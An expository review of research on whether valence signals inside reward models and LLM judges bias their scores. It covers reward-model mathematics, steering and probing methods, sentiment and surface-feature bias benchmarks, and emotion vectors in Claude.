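# Internal valence representations and evaluative bias in reward models and LLM judges

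## What do reward models and LLM judges compute, and how could valence affect them?

Reward models and large language model (LLM) judges are AI systems that grade the answers of other AI systems. Chatbot developers need to compare millions of pairs of answers. Having people do it all would be too slow and expensive, so models do much of the grading. A reward model is a language model retrained to give an answer a single number, the reward. An LLM judge is a general LLM prompted to grade an answer or choose between answers. The term "evaluator" refers to both.

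The scores matter because they affect other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model called the policy writes answers, a reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy will tend to produce more of it. Developers also use evaluators to filter training data, to keep the best of several drafts and to compare finished models.

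Language models also carry internal signals that separate good from bad and pleasant from unpleasant. Researchers describe these signals in terms of valence, which is how positively or negatively the model represents something. The term comes from the psychology of emotion, but using it here implies nothing about whether a model feels anything. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models treat positive and negative words differently. This raises the possibility that when an evaluator judges an answer helpful, correct or safe, it really measures how pleasant the answer is. Whether this is plausible depends on what an evaluator computes.

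### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Give each answer a hidden positive strength p, and let A beat B with probability pA / (pA + pB). Then write each strength as e to the power r, where r can be any number. The result is

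P(A beats B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 2, its probability of being preferred is about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to give higher rewards to the answers people chose. The loss on each pair is −log sigmoid(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected one), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2 and about 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore change it most, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

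The machinery is simple. A language model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next word. Developers take that layer off and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, put in its place a linear projection from the model's final internal state to one number:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the list of numbers the model has computed at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. Engineers call this last layer the reward head.

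The formula contains only the difference rA − rB, so adding 100 to every reward does not change any prediction. A reward of 3 therefore means little unless we know the reward for another answer to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

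The learning rule also shows where a valence effect could come from. On each pair, training moves w slightly towards hA − hB, the difference between the internal states for the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answers are warmer on average than the rejected ones, and warmth shows up consistently in h, then w will acquire some sensitivity to warmth. The label records which answer the annotator chose but not why, so if warm answers in the data are also more accurate, the comparisons alone cannot determine which of the two properties the head should reward.

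Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This training can introduce the same confusion between warmth and accuracy, but there is no reward head to inspect.

### How a judge reaches a grade or a choice

An LLM judge needs no new head and often no new training. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a language model that generates an evaluation from the material to be graded and a context, usually a prompt template. The judge may give a score (commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 10), answer a yes-or-no question such as whether an article supports a sentence, choose between two answers with or without the option of a tie, or select from a longer list. With one widely copied template, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the judge writes a short explanation, then A or B to choose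 an answer or C for a tie.

An LLM judge produces its verdict by predicting tokens. Its last layer gives every possible next token a score, and for a choice between the letters A and B, the probability of A relative to B is the sigmoid of the difference between their two scores. This calculation has the same form as in a reward model. Researchers often track the difference (equivalently, the gap between the two log probabilities) instead of the choice alone, because the difference can change even when the choice doesn't.

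Judges are more complicated than reward models in two ways. A reward model processes each answer separately, but a judge comparing two answers has both in its input, so its internal state when it gives its verdict mixes information about the two. A judge that writes an explanation first can also be influenced by what it wrote. A shift in its internal state might make the explanation more negative, which might then lower the grade.

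*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scoring bias in a way that works for both reward models and LLM judges. If two versions of an answer differ only on the surface, such as in tone or stated author, and have the same facts and logic, an unbiased judge gives them the same score on average. Any systematic difference is scoring bias. This definition covers only inputs and scores, while the question about valence concerns what happens between them.

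### Activations, directions and the tools for working with them

At each layer and each token, a language model computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation. The h in the reward formula is the last of these activations. A direction is a line through the space of all possible activations. Most of this research relies on the working assumption that some properties vary along such lines, increasing one way and decreasing the other.

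Researchers commonly find a direction by averaging the activations for examples that have a property and subtracting the average for examples that lack it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) builds a valence direction this way from short first-person passages, contrasting states such as contentment and relief with states such as distress and dread. It then removes the ten strongest patterns of variation among neutral passages, so that the direction does not just reflect how text varies in general. The paper studies models that write and make choices, not models that grade. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference of averages to reward models, using the activation just before the reward head.

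A probe is a simple classifier or regressor, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones. If a probe can distinguish cheerful answers from bleak ones using a reward model's activations, those activations contain information about the difference.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to a model's activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + a·v, where a is the strength. The researcher then checks whether the output changes.

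Nulling a direction removes the part of an activation that lies along it. For a direction v of length 1, the activation h becomes h − (v·h)v. The part at right angles to v doesn't change.

Any large enough change to a model's activations may disturb the model, so researchers also steer by the same amount along random directions as a control. If valence steering changes the score and random steering does not, the effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the change.

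### What valence is not

People use several related terms almost interchangeably, and they cite experiments on what one term describes as evidence about what another describes. Suppose a user shows an AI system a footbridge design and asks whether it is safe.

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of the wording. "What a lovely design!" has positive sentiment. Valence, as used here, is a property of the model's internal state. The two can differ, as when "wonderful, the bridge is down again" uses a cheerful word to describe a bad event. The passages that researchers use to extract valence directions nearly always differ in wording as well, so a supposed valence direction may partly track sentiment. To address this problem, Berg and Kaiser compare the effect that steering has through the visible text (the text channel) with any effect that remains when the text is identical and only the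 model's stored computation differs (the hidden-state channel).

Quality is how well an answer meets the standard at issue. "No, it will fail under load" may be the best possible answer about the bridge, even though it is bad news. Agreement is whether the answer sides with the user. It can also be positive or negative in tone, and "you're right, it's hopeless" is an example of negative agreement. Rewarding agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy is sycophancy. Preference is what a model chooses when it has options. A model might consistently choose to write a eulogy over an advertisement, but this would not show that it represents death as pleasant.

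Quality is the hardest property to separate from valence. An evaluator must represent good answers as good in some sense to do its job. If "valence" means whatever internal signal marks an answer as good, then valence drives verdicts by definition, and this does not imply bias. The interesting claim is that a general signal, the same one that distinguishes descriptions of holidays from descriptions of funerals, also determines whether the evaluator accepts a proof as correct.

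### Three hypotheses

1. The single-signal hypothesis: one general valence signal drives most of an evaluator's verdicts. Helpfulness, correctness and safety scores would largely be the same measurement under different names.
2. The one-input hypothesis: valence has a real effect on verdicts but is one influence among several, alongside more specific signals for things such as length, agreement, factual accuracy or a confident manner.
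3. The correlation hypothesis: valence has no effect of its own. It goes along with high scores because good answers tend to be positively worded. A helpful reply solves the problem and sounds pleased about it, whereas a useless one apologises.

Under the single-signal hypothesis, one correction could fix many biases, but it would risk ruining the evaluator by leaving it little to grade with. If valence is one input among several, removing it should reduce tone bias but leave sycophancy and length bias mostly unchanged. If valence only correlates with the score, removing it achieves nothing, and a monitor that uses valence to detect bias will fail once good answers no longer sound cheerful.

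### A worked example

A linear reward head computes r = w·h + b from the final activation h. Steering h with strength a along a valence direction v of length 1 changes the reward to w·(h + a·v) + b, which is the original reward plus a(w·v). The quantity w·v is the head's sensitivity to valence. If it is zero, steering the final activation along v does not change the reward at any strength.

If w·v is 0.1 and a is 4, steering adds 0.4 to an answer's reward. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.0 and answer B has a reward of 1.2. A's probability of winning is then sigmoid(1.0 − 1.2), or 0.45. Steering the model only while it scores A raises A's reward to 1.4 and its probability of winning to 0.55, so A becomes the preferred answer even though the text of both answers is unchanged.

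If both answers gain 0.4, their rewards rise to 1.4 and 1.6, but the gap is still 0.2 and A's probability of winning is still 0.45. The choice between the two drafts doesn't change, but a filter that keeps every answer above 1.3 would now keep both instead of neither. The same problem can affect a judge that grades one answer at a time against a pass mark. An experiment that records only pairwise choices can therefore miss a valence effect completely, while recording only absolute scores can make a harmless shift look serious.

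So far the valence has come from outside. To see how much the valence already present contributes, split the reward into two parts:

r = (w·v)(v·h) + everything else

If v·h, the natural amount of valence, is 3 for A and 1 for B, valence supplies 0.3 of A's reward and 0.1 of B's. Nulling v leaves rewards of 0.7 for A and 1.1 for B, which lowers A's probability of winning from 0.45 to 0.40. If v·h is instead 2 for both answers, nulling lowers both rewards by 0.2 and doesn't affect the choice, although steering A alone with strength 4 would still reverse it. Steering along a direction can therefore change a choice even when that direction makes no difference to the choice in ordinary use.

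The split also makes the three hypotheses precise for the head. On the single-signal hypothesis, differences in the valence term account for most of the score gaps between answers. On the one-input hypothesis, they account for a modest share. On the correlation hypothesis, w·v is about zero, and v·h rises and falls with other features that raise the score. These statements are exact only for the final activation. A change at an earlier layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the head, so researchers have to measure its effect rather than calculate it from w.

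### What each kind of evidence shows

The weakest kind of evidence is that a probe can recover valence from an evaluator's activations, and perhaps that the probe's output predicts the score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that activations can hold information that later layers never use, and that a probe may have learned something that only correlates with its target. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels helps rule out memorisation, but it doesn't show that the evaluator uses the information. Probe results also can't distinguish between the three hypotheses here, because all three predict that a valence probe on a reward model would succeed and that its output would track the reward.

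Steering is stronger evidence because researchers change the signal and measure the effect. If adding valence raises scores, the evaluator can respond to valence, which counts against a strict version of the correlation hypothesis. Xu and colleagues, who steer LLM judges, note that steering shows that a direction is sufficient to move scores, but not whether biased scores normally arise that way. Strong steering may produce activations that never occur without it.

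*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) describes limits of the random-direction control in models that answer questions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction; with 5,000 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is about 0.014. A random direction therefore barely overlaps with w, and a direction that tracks length or politeness could outperform it as easily as one that tracks valence. Luo and colleagues add that pushes of equal size can have unequal effects, because models are more sensitive along some directions than others. They therefore match directions by how far each shifts the model's output on unrelated text. For evaluators, a more informative comparison would be with directions for agreement, length or confidence, matched in the same way.

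Steering a pairwise judge as it gives its verdict might raise the probability of the token "A" without making the judge rate answer A any higher. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates these two effects in forced choices by changing how the answers are encoded, for instance by reversing the labels. If steering changes the judge's evaluation of an answer, the effect should stay with that answer when its label changes.

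Removing a valence signal tests whether the evaluator ordinarily depends on it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that choose moves in a maze, distinguishes this from steering, which tests whether behaviour is susceptible to a direction. The two tests can disagree, as the step from steering to nulling in the worked example suggests. Removal is also hard to interpret. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path, as Barez and colleagues point out. If behaviour changes a lot, the removal may have damaged something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) covers both incomplete removal and damage to correlated properties. A reward model that grades badly after nulling might have lost its valence signal, or it might have lost part of its quality signal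 because the two directions overlap.

The strongest evidence would show that a natural cue, such as a cheerful tone, affects the score through the valence direction. Suppose a researcher writes two versions of an answer with the same content, one neutral and one cheerful, and the cheerful version scores 0.5 higher. The researcher then reruns the cheerful version with its valence component held at the value it had for the neutral one. This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run into another. If the advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, most of the effect of tone went through that component. If it stays near 0.5, tone affects the score by some other route, even if steering along the direction changes the score.

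Even this result would not settle whether the direction represents valence. Li and colleagues argue that anyone who interprets a direction should say in advance which changes to the input should affect its reading and which should not. A valence direction should give much the same reading for a piece of bad news whether it is written as a number or a sentence, and the reading should not depend on an answer's length. Testing a single cue, such as tone, would also not distinguish the single-signal hypothesis from the one-input hypothesis, since both predict that some of the effect of tone runs through valence. The single-signal hypothesis also requires that the same component account for most of the difference in score between correct and incorrect proofs, and between safe and dangerous instructions, including when the better answer is the unpleasant one.

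## Do evaluators score positive wording higher when the content is the same?

If one general valence signal drives an evaluator's verdicts, researchers should be able to detect it from the verdicts alone. Rewriting an answer in a more cheerful tone, with the same facts, should raise its score, and rewriting it in a gloomy tone should lower it. Experiments only partly match this prediction. A gloomy tone does hurt an answer's chances with LLM judges, sometimes badly, but a cheerful tone usually hurts them too. Reward models tend to score positive words higher when the question asks for something good, and negative words higher when it asks for something bad. A fixed bias toward positive wording would not produce either pattern.

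### How judges treat emotional rewriting

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Justice or Prejudice?*. Their framework, CALM, tests for twelve kinds of bias, including sentiment, by changing one thing in what a judge sees and checking whether the verdict changes. For the sentiment test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 maths and science questions. The worse answer still had to be correct and complete, but it was less clear, less coherent and less satisfying to the user. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer in each pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Six models judged each pair before and after the rewriting: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4 and Qwen2-72B.

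The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the better answer received the emotional tone.

| Tone added to the better answer | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 61% | 80% | 72% |
| Sad | 26% | 66% | 36% |
| Angry | 24% | 64% | 36% |
| Fearful | 24% | 64% | 34% |

For five of the six judges, a sad, angry or fearful tone changed the verdict on well over half of the pairs. ChatGPT, the weakest model of the six, was the most stable. Random variation explains very little of this effect, because judges shown the same pair twice repeated their verdict at least 97% of the time.

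Negative tones hurt answers much more than a cheerful tone did, as a valence account would predict. But a cheerful tone also changed between 20% and 39% of verdicts, and Ye and colleagues conclude that judges generally resist emotional language of any kind. Neutral answers did better than both gloomy and cheerful ones, a pattern that can't come from a signal that simply raises the score as the tone becomes more positive. Valence might still explain why cheerful answers did better than sad ones, but something else, such as a penalty for an unsuitable style, has to explain why both did worse than neutral ones.

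A cheerful tone rarely led judges to prefer the worse answer, which is the effect that matters more if the concern is judges approving bad answers. Rewriting the worse answer cheerfully changed 8% of verdicts on average, compared with 5% to 6% for a sad, angry or fearful tone. The small gap is hard to interpret because the measure counts every changed verdict, including those where the judge first picked the worse answer and then switched to the better one.

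A deeper problem with calling these results bias is that tone may be a legitimate part of an answer's quality. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first preferred a plain explanation to a chatty one. The rewritten plain explanation kept the same reasoning but scolded the reader and ended by telling them to get it right. Claude then chose the chatty answer. It acknowledged that the angry answer was more direct and precise, but wrote that its confrontational tone might put users off.

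That is a reasonable thing for a judge to say, since the prompt asked it to consider helpfulness and an angry answer to a dictionary question isn't very helpful. Both answers in each pair were also factually correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer and more satisfying to read. Making it angry or miserable therefore removed part of the advantage that was supposed to decide the comparison. The experiment shows that tone has a large effect on judges when two answers are equally accurate, but not that tone outweighs accuracy.

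### When the emotional tone is on the wrong answer

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that question, and covers reward models as well as judges. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers for which human annotators had recorded a preference. For the sentiment test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing emotional tone from the preferred answer and adding it to the rejected one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped every pair on which it no longer agreed with the human preference, leaving 397 of 500 pairs.

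The reported rate is the share of an evaluator's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. If a judge was right on 300 of the original pairs and wrong on 30 of those 300 afterwards, its rate is 10%.

Among the eleven judges, the rate ranged from 3.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 51.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained for grading. The large general-purpose models did well, with rates of 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.3% for o4-mini. The four models fine-tuned as judges had rates of 20.6% or more. The seven reward models had rates between 4.7% and 14.9%.

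The same benchmark also tests other surface features, using the same kind of rewriting. These rates are averages over the eleven judges and the seven reward models.

| Feature added to the rejected answer | Judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 39.0% | 24.6% |
| Attractive formatting | 33.7% | 36.2% |
| Agreement with or flattery of the user | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| Confident manner | 27.0% | 17.6% |
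| Specific detail | 26.6% | 19.0% |
| Citations and appeals to authority | 22.0% | 7.7% |
| Emotional tone | 17.9% | 9.8% |

Emotional tone is the weakest of the seven for judges and the second weakest for reward models. In every reward model, attractive formatting overturned at least three times as many correct verdicts as emotional tone did. This is some evidence against the single-signal hypothesis. If evaluators mostly measured how pleasant an answer is, pleasant wording should be one of the most effective ways to overturn their correct verdicts, and headings and bold type should be much less effective.

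I would not rely too heavily on the ranking, though, because nobody has measured whether the emotional edits and the formatting edits are comparable in size. A rewriting model might add one "wonderful" in one test and restructure the whole answer in another.

The rates also include some noise, because rewriting an answer can change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the intended feature. Although the benchmark has no version in which the model rewrites the answers but leaves their tone neutral, the other tests give a rough idea of how large the noise could be. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models, added citations overturned 3.6% of correct verdicts and emotional tone overturned 4.7%. If rewriting causes about as much noise in both tests, tone may account for as little as one percentage point of that 4.7%. Filtering may instead make the rates too low, because Gemini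 2.5 Pro removed the pairs on which tone changed its own preference, and other evaluators might also have gone wrong on those pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also reduced the biases while largely preserving grading accuracy, by training on extra rejected answers that had the misleading features. For a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate across all the biases fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. Agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 90% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, but fell from 60.6% to 56.6% on the harder JudgeBench.

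The training may have taught the reward model to penalize these features rather than ignore them, because the extra training answers were always rejected ones. Before the training, the model was right on 79.8% of the original pairs and 60.0% of the altered ones. Afterwards, it was right on 77.2% and 83.7%, whereas a model that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. A model that penalized warmth would pass a test in which the wrong answer is the warm one, but it would score warm answers too low when they are right.

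### Searching for biases without a fixed list

Both benchmarks test biases that the researchers thought of in advance. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases. It starts with a short list of known biases, and a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites rejected answers to reflect them. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its choices. The teacher reads the explanations the judge gave for its mistaken choices, names the bias that seems responsible, and adds it to a list of candidates. A candidate stays on the list if the judge's error rate on JudgeBench rises when the wrong answers are rewritten to reflect that bias.

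The researchers tested this on seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The number of confirmed biases ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the average error rate rose from 42.5% to 49.4%. Sentiment was one of the seven biases on the starting list, but the paper gives no separate error rate for it, so we can't tell from these figures how much tone contributes.

The names of the discovered biases are more informative. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct includes "excitement bias", a preference for thrilling stories, and "engagement bias", a preference for emotionally appealing options. Most of the others concern detail, complexity, explanation or practical instructions. None of the 14 confirmed biases for Qwen3-8B is about tone. This is weak evidence, because the system is supposed to discard candidates that duplicate the starting list, and sentiment was already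 on it. (Length was on it too, however, and still turned up among the 14.)

In a side experiment that avoids that problem, Lai and colleagues restarted the search on three judges with a list containing only social biases, such as stereotypes about gender and race. Sentiment bias was now something the search could discover. The search rediscovered length bias in all three judges but did not list sentiment bias for any of them. The nearest matches were preferences for engaging, vivid or dramatic writing. The method relies on what judges write about their own mistakes, so it could miss an influence that they never mention. Still, an open-ended search would probably have found positive tone if it were the main cause of these judges' errors.

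### Scoring every word as an answer

Reward models allow a more exhaustive test because they return a number for any answer. Christian and colleagues asked ten of them "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

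The study measured sentiment with two dictionaries that psychologists use. One labels words as positive or negative, and the other, AFINN-111, rates them from −5 to 5. Positive words received higher rewards under both dictionaries. This is unsurprising, since "love" is a better answer to the question than "cancer".

In eight of the ten models, reward also rose more with each additional point of sentiment among positive words than among negative words. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because annotators are usually asked which answer is better, not which is worse. If so, reward models may be least able to distinguish between harmful answers, which safety training needs them to score precisely.

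Some of the lowest-ranked terms are not unpleasant. One model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, which have no emotional tone, and to words for gay people. Another gave very low scores to violent words and slurs, but also to "pathologist". The researchers attribute the low scores for words about minority groups to training data in which such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. A reward model can therefore penalise a word because of where it appeared in training, even if the word is not negative.

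### Asking for the worst thing

When Christian and colleagues changed one word of the question to ask for the *worst* thing ever, negative words received higher rewards than positive ones. Reward also changed more steeply among negative words than among positive ones, reversing the earlier asymmetry. This second reversal was significant on average, but only five of the ten models showed it.

This rules out the simplest version of the valence account, in which a reward model scores positive words like "love" above negative words like "cancer" whatever the question. The models seem to reward words that fit the question, including terrible words when the question asks for something terrible.

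A fixed liking could still exist underneath. Suppose that the reward rises by 0.5 per point of sentiment when the question asks for the best thing, and falls by 0.3 per point when it asks for the worst. (These numbers are invented.) If fit matters equally in both cases, it contributes 0.4 in whichever direction the question requires, and a constant liking for positive words contributes 0.1:

best: 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

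worst: −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3

The change of sign tells us that fit is the larger of the two, but not that the liking is zero.

Some results hint that the effect isn't zero. Non-committal replies such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible" scored well on both the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions. Christian and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find longer high-scoring answers for one small model. For the greatest thing, it found short answers built around "life" and "love", with rewards of about 9, while the best answers it found for the worst thing were built around "regret" and "despair", with rewards of 4.6 and 3.4. When the question no longer required one word, the top answers to the "worst" question avoided naming anything bad and called the matter subjective or impossible to measure. The researchers suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where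 it is appropriate.

The gap between 9 and 4 is poor evidence that evaluators score positive wording higher, because rewards for different prompts are not comparable. The success of evasive answers is better evidence, although evasiveness is not the same as positivity.

A comparison with people also gives mixed evidence. The researchers took rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts, and had the reward models score the same items as candidates for the greatest thing ever. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first. Visitors to the site put "Universe" first, while the models placed it 320th on average. The models therefore seem to favour emotionally warm items more than the visitors did. But the visitors ranked "The Holocaust" last, while most of the models ranked it substantially higher. A model that scored items mainly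 by valence should have put it at the bottom too.

Common words tended to receive higher rewards, and positive words are often said to be more common in English, so the effects of word frequency and sentiment could be mistaken for each other. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, common words still had a significant advantage in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Word frequency therefore seems to affect the reward separately from sentiment, at least in some models.

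### Biases inherited from the base model

Warm answers in the preference data are only one possible source of valence in a reward model. Developers build reward models from language models that are already trained, and a reward model may inherit preferences from the language model it was built from.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten reward models and 54 questions, half asking for something good and half for something bad. It compared how the models ranked two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based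 models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for something bad. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

The differences between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models also appear in the answers that training would reinforce most. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

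The researchers found the same split in the language models underneath, both before and after those models had learned to follow instructions. To compare the models word by word, they treated the difference between them as if it were a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, its score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The first factor, the average of the two models' probabilities for a word, keeps words that neither model would write from dominating the ranking. The second, the natural log of Llama's probability divided by Gemma's, is positive if Llama favours the word. For example, if Llama gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gave it 0.1, the score would be 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. When the researchers compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom"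 scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested.

To check whether the training data caused the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from different base models, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly persistent as they added more preference data.

"Freedom" and "love" are both positive words, so a general signal for good and bad would not explain why one family of reward models leans towards freedom and another towards love. Something more specific about the content must be involved, and at least part of it existed before anyone collected preference labels. Removing warm but inaccurate answers from the preference data might therefore leave some of an evaluator's bias in place.

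### Different meanings of "sentiment"

These studies all report on sentiment, but they vary different things and count different outcomes.

| Study | What varies | What counts as an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | One answer becomes cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | Any change in the verdict |
| Zhou and colleagues | The preferred answer loses emotional tone and the rejected one gains it | A correct verdict becomes wrong |
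| Lai and colleagues | The wrong answer reflects a bias from a list that includes sentiment | A higher error rate, with no separate figure for sentiment |
| Christian and colleagues | The answer is a different word | A relationship between reward and the word's dictionary rating |

Only the rewriting experiments try to hold the content constant. In the one-word test, replacing "love" with "despair" changes the answer as well as its tone. The one-word results therefore show how reward models score pleasant and unpleasant things, but not whether a correct proof would score higher if it were worded more positively. One-word replies are also very unlike the paragraphs that reward models are trained on.

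Even the rewriting experiments use different definitions of sentiment bias. Ye and colleagues separate four emotions and find that cheerfulness and sadness have very different effects. Zhou and colleagues define the bias as a response to emotional tone in general. Their example contrasts a wrong answer that calls itself wonderful and exciting with a right answer that begins with "regrettably", but their results do not separate positive from negative emotion. These different definitions may help explain why estimates of the effect vary so much. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues found that negative sentiment had almost no effect on scores, while in the CALM experiment a sad tone overturned most verdicts.

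Length adds to the uncertainty, since a model told to add emotion will usually add words. On RewardBench, Lai and colleagues rewrote the rejected answers to reflect various biases, which raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Cutting the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length removed most of that increase, bringing the error rate down to 27.9%. This probably exaggerates the role of length, because cutting off the end of an answer also makes it worse in other ways. Neither of the experiments that isolate emotional tone includes a similar check.

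## How do language models represent positive and negative valence?

An evaluator might give a gloomy answer a low score because of a general valence signal or because of something narrower, such as a penalty for unsuitable style. Its scores cannot distinguish the two, so researchers have to look inside the model. Several groups did so in 2026 and found directions that separate good from bad and respond to meaning as well as wording. Steering along these directions could change what a model wrote or chose. The models in these experiments were writing, identifying emotions, or choosing between activities and places, not grading answers.

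### How researchers extract a valence direction

Berg and Kaiser began with 448 short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 56 for each of four pleasant and four unpleasant states. Another 96 passages were neutral. Many passages convey the state through events. In one relief passage, a doctor explains that a shadow on a scan is nothing.

For each model, the researchers record the activation at each token in a middle layer and average over the tokens, so that each passage becomes one vector. They then take the difference between the positive and negative averages and remove the ten main directions of variation in neutral text:

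v = (I − UᵀU)(h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the two averages, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of U are the ten neutral directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.

Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for positive passages and (1, −1) for negative ones. The difference is (4, 3). If neutral passages vary mainly in the first number, perhaps because it tracks formality, the correction removes the 4 and leaves (0, 3).

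The correction can't remove everything unwanted. For example, cheerful vocabulary may vary little among neutral passages, so its influence can remain in the final direction. Neutral passages may also differ slightly in valence, in which case the correction removes some of the valence signal.

Different methods can find very different directions for valence. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) averaged activations for each of nine emotions and took the line along which those averages differed most. This line was nearly perpendicular to the directions that another method derives from contrasting pairs, even for the same concepts (mean absolute cosine 0.038). Two papers could therefore both describe steering "valence" while steering along nearly unrelated directions.

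### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic started from individual emotions. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in total. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onward. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed the main patterns of variation in neutral transcripts, which gave them one "emotion vector" per word.

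The method doesn't label any emotion as good or bad, so valence would stand out only if it were a major difference between the vectors themselves. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the vectors vary most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. The first line accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for another 15% and roughly matched arousal, the intensity of an emotion, with serene and reflective states at one end and angry or playful ones at the other. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first line correlated with pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66.

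Valence is therefore the largest single difference between these emotion vectors, but other differences account for most of the variation. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this arrangement very surprising, since emotion words alone might produce a similar one.

A more telling test changed only the dose in a user's message, from 1,000 mg of Tylenol to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In both versions, the user says that they feel great after taking it, that their pain is gone, and that they would like help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the activation along the "terrified" vector was higher at the higher dose. The message is cheerful in both versions, so the later layers must represent something about the situation.

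The same study tested whether emotion vectors affect preferences. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers also measured activation along the emotion vectors while Claude read the name of each activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's rating, and activation along the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

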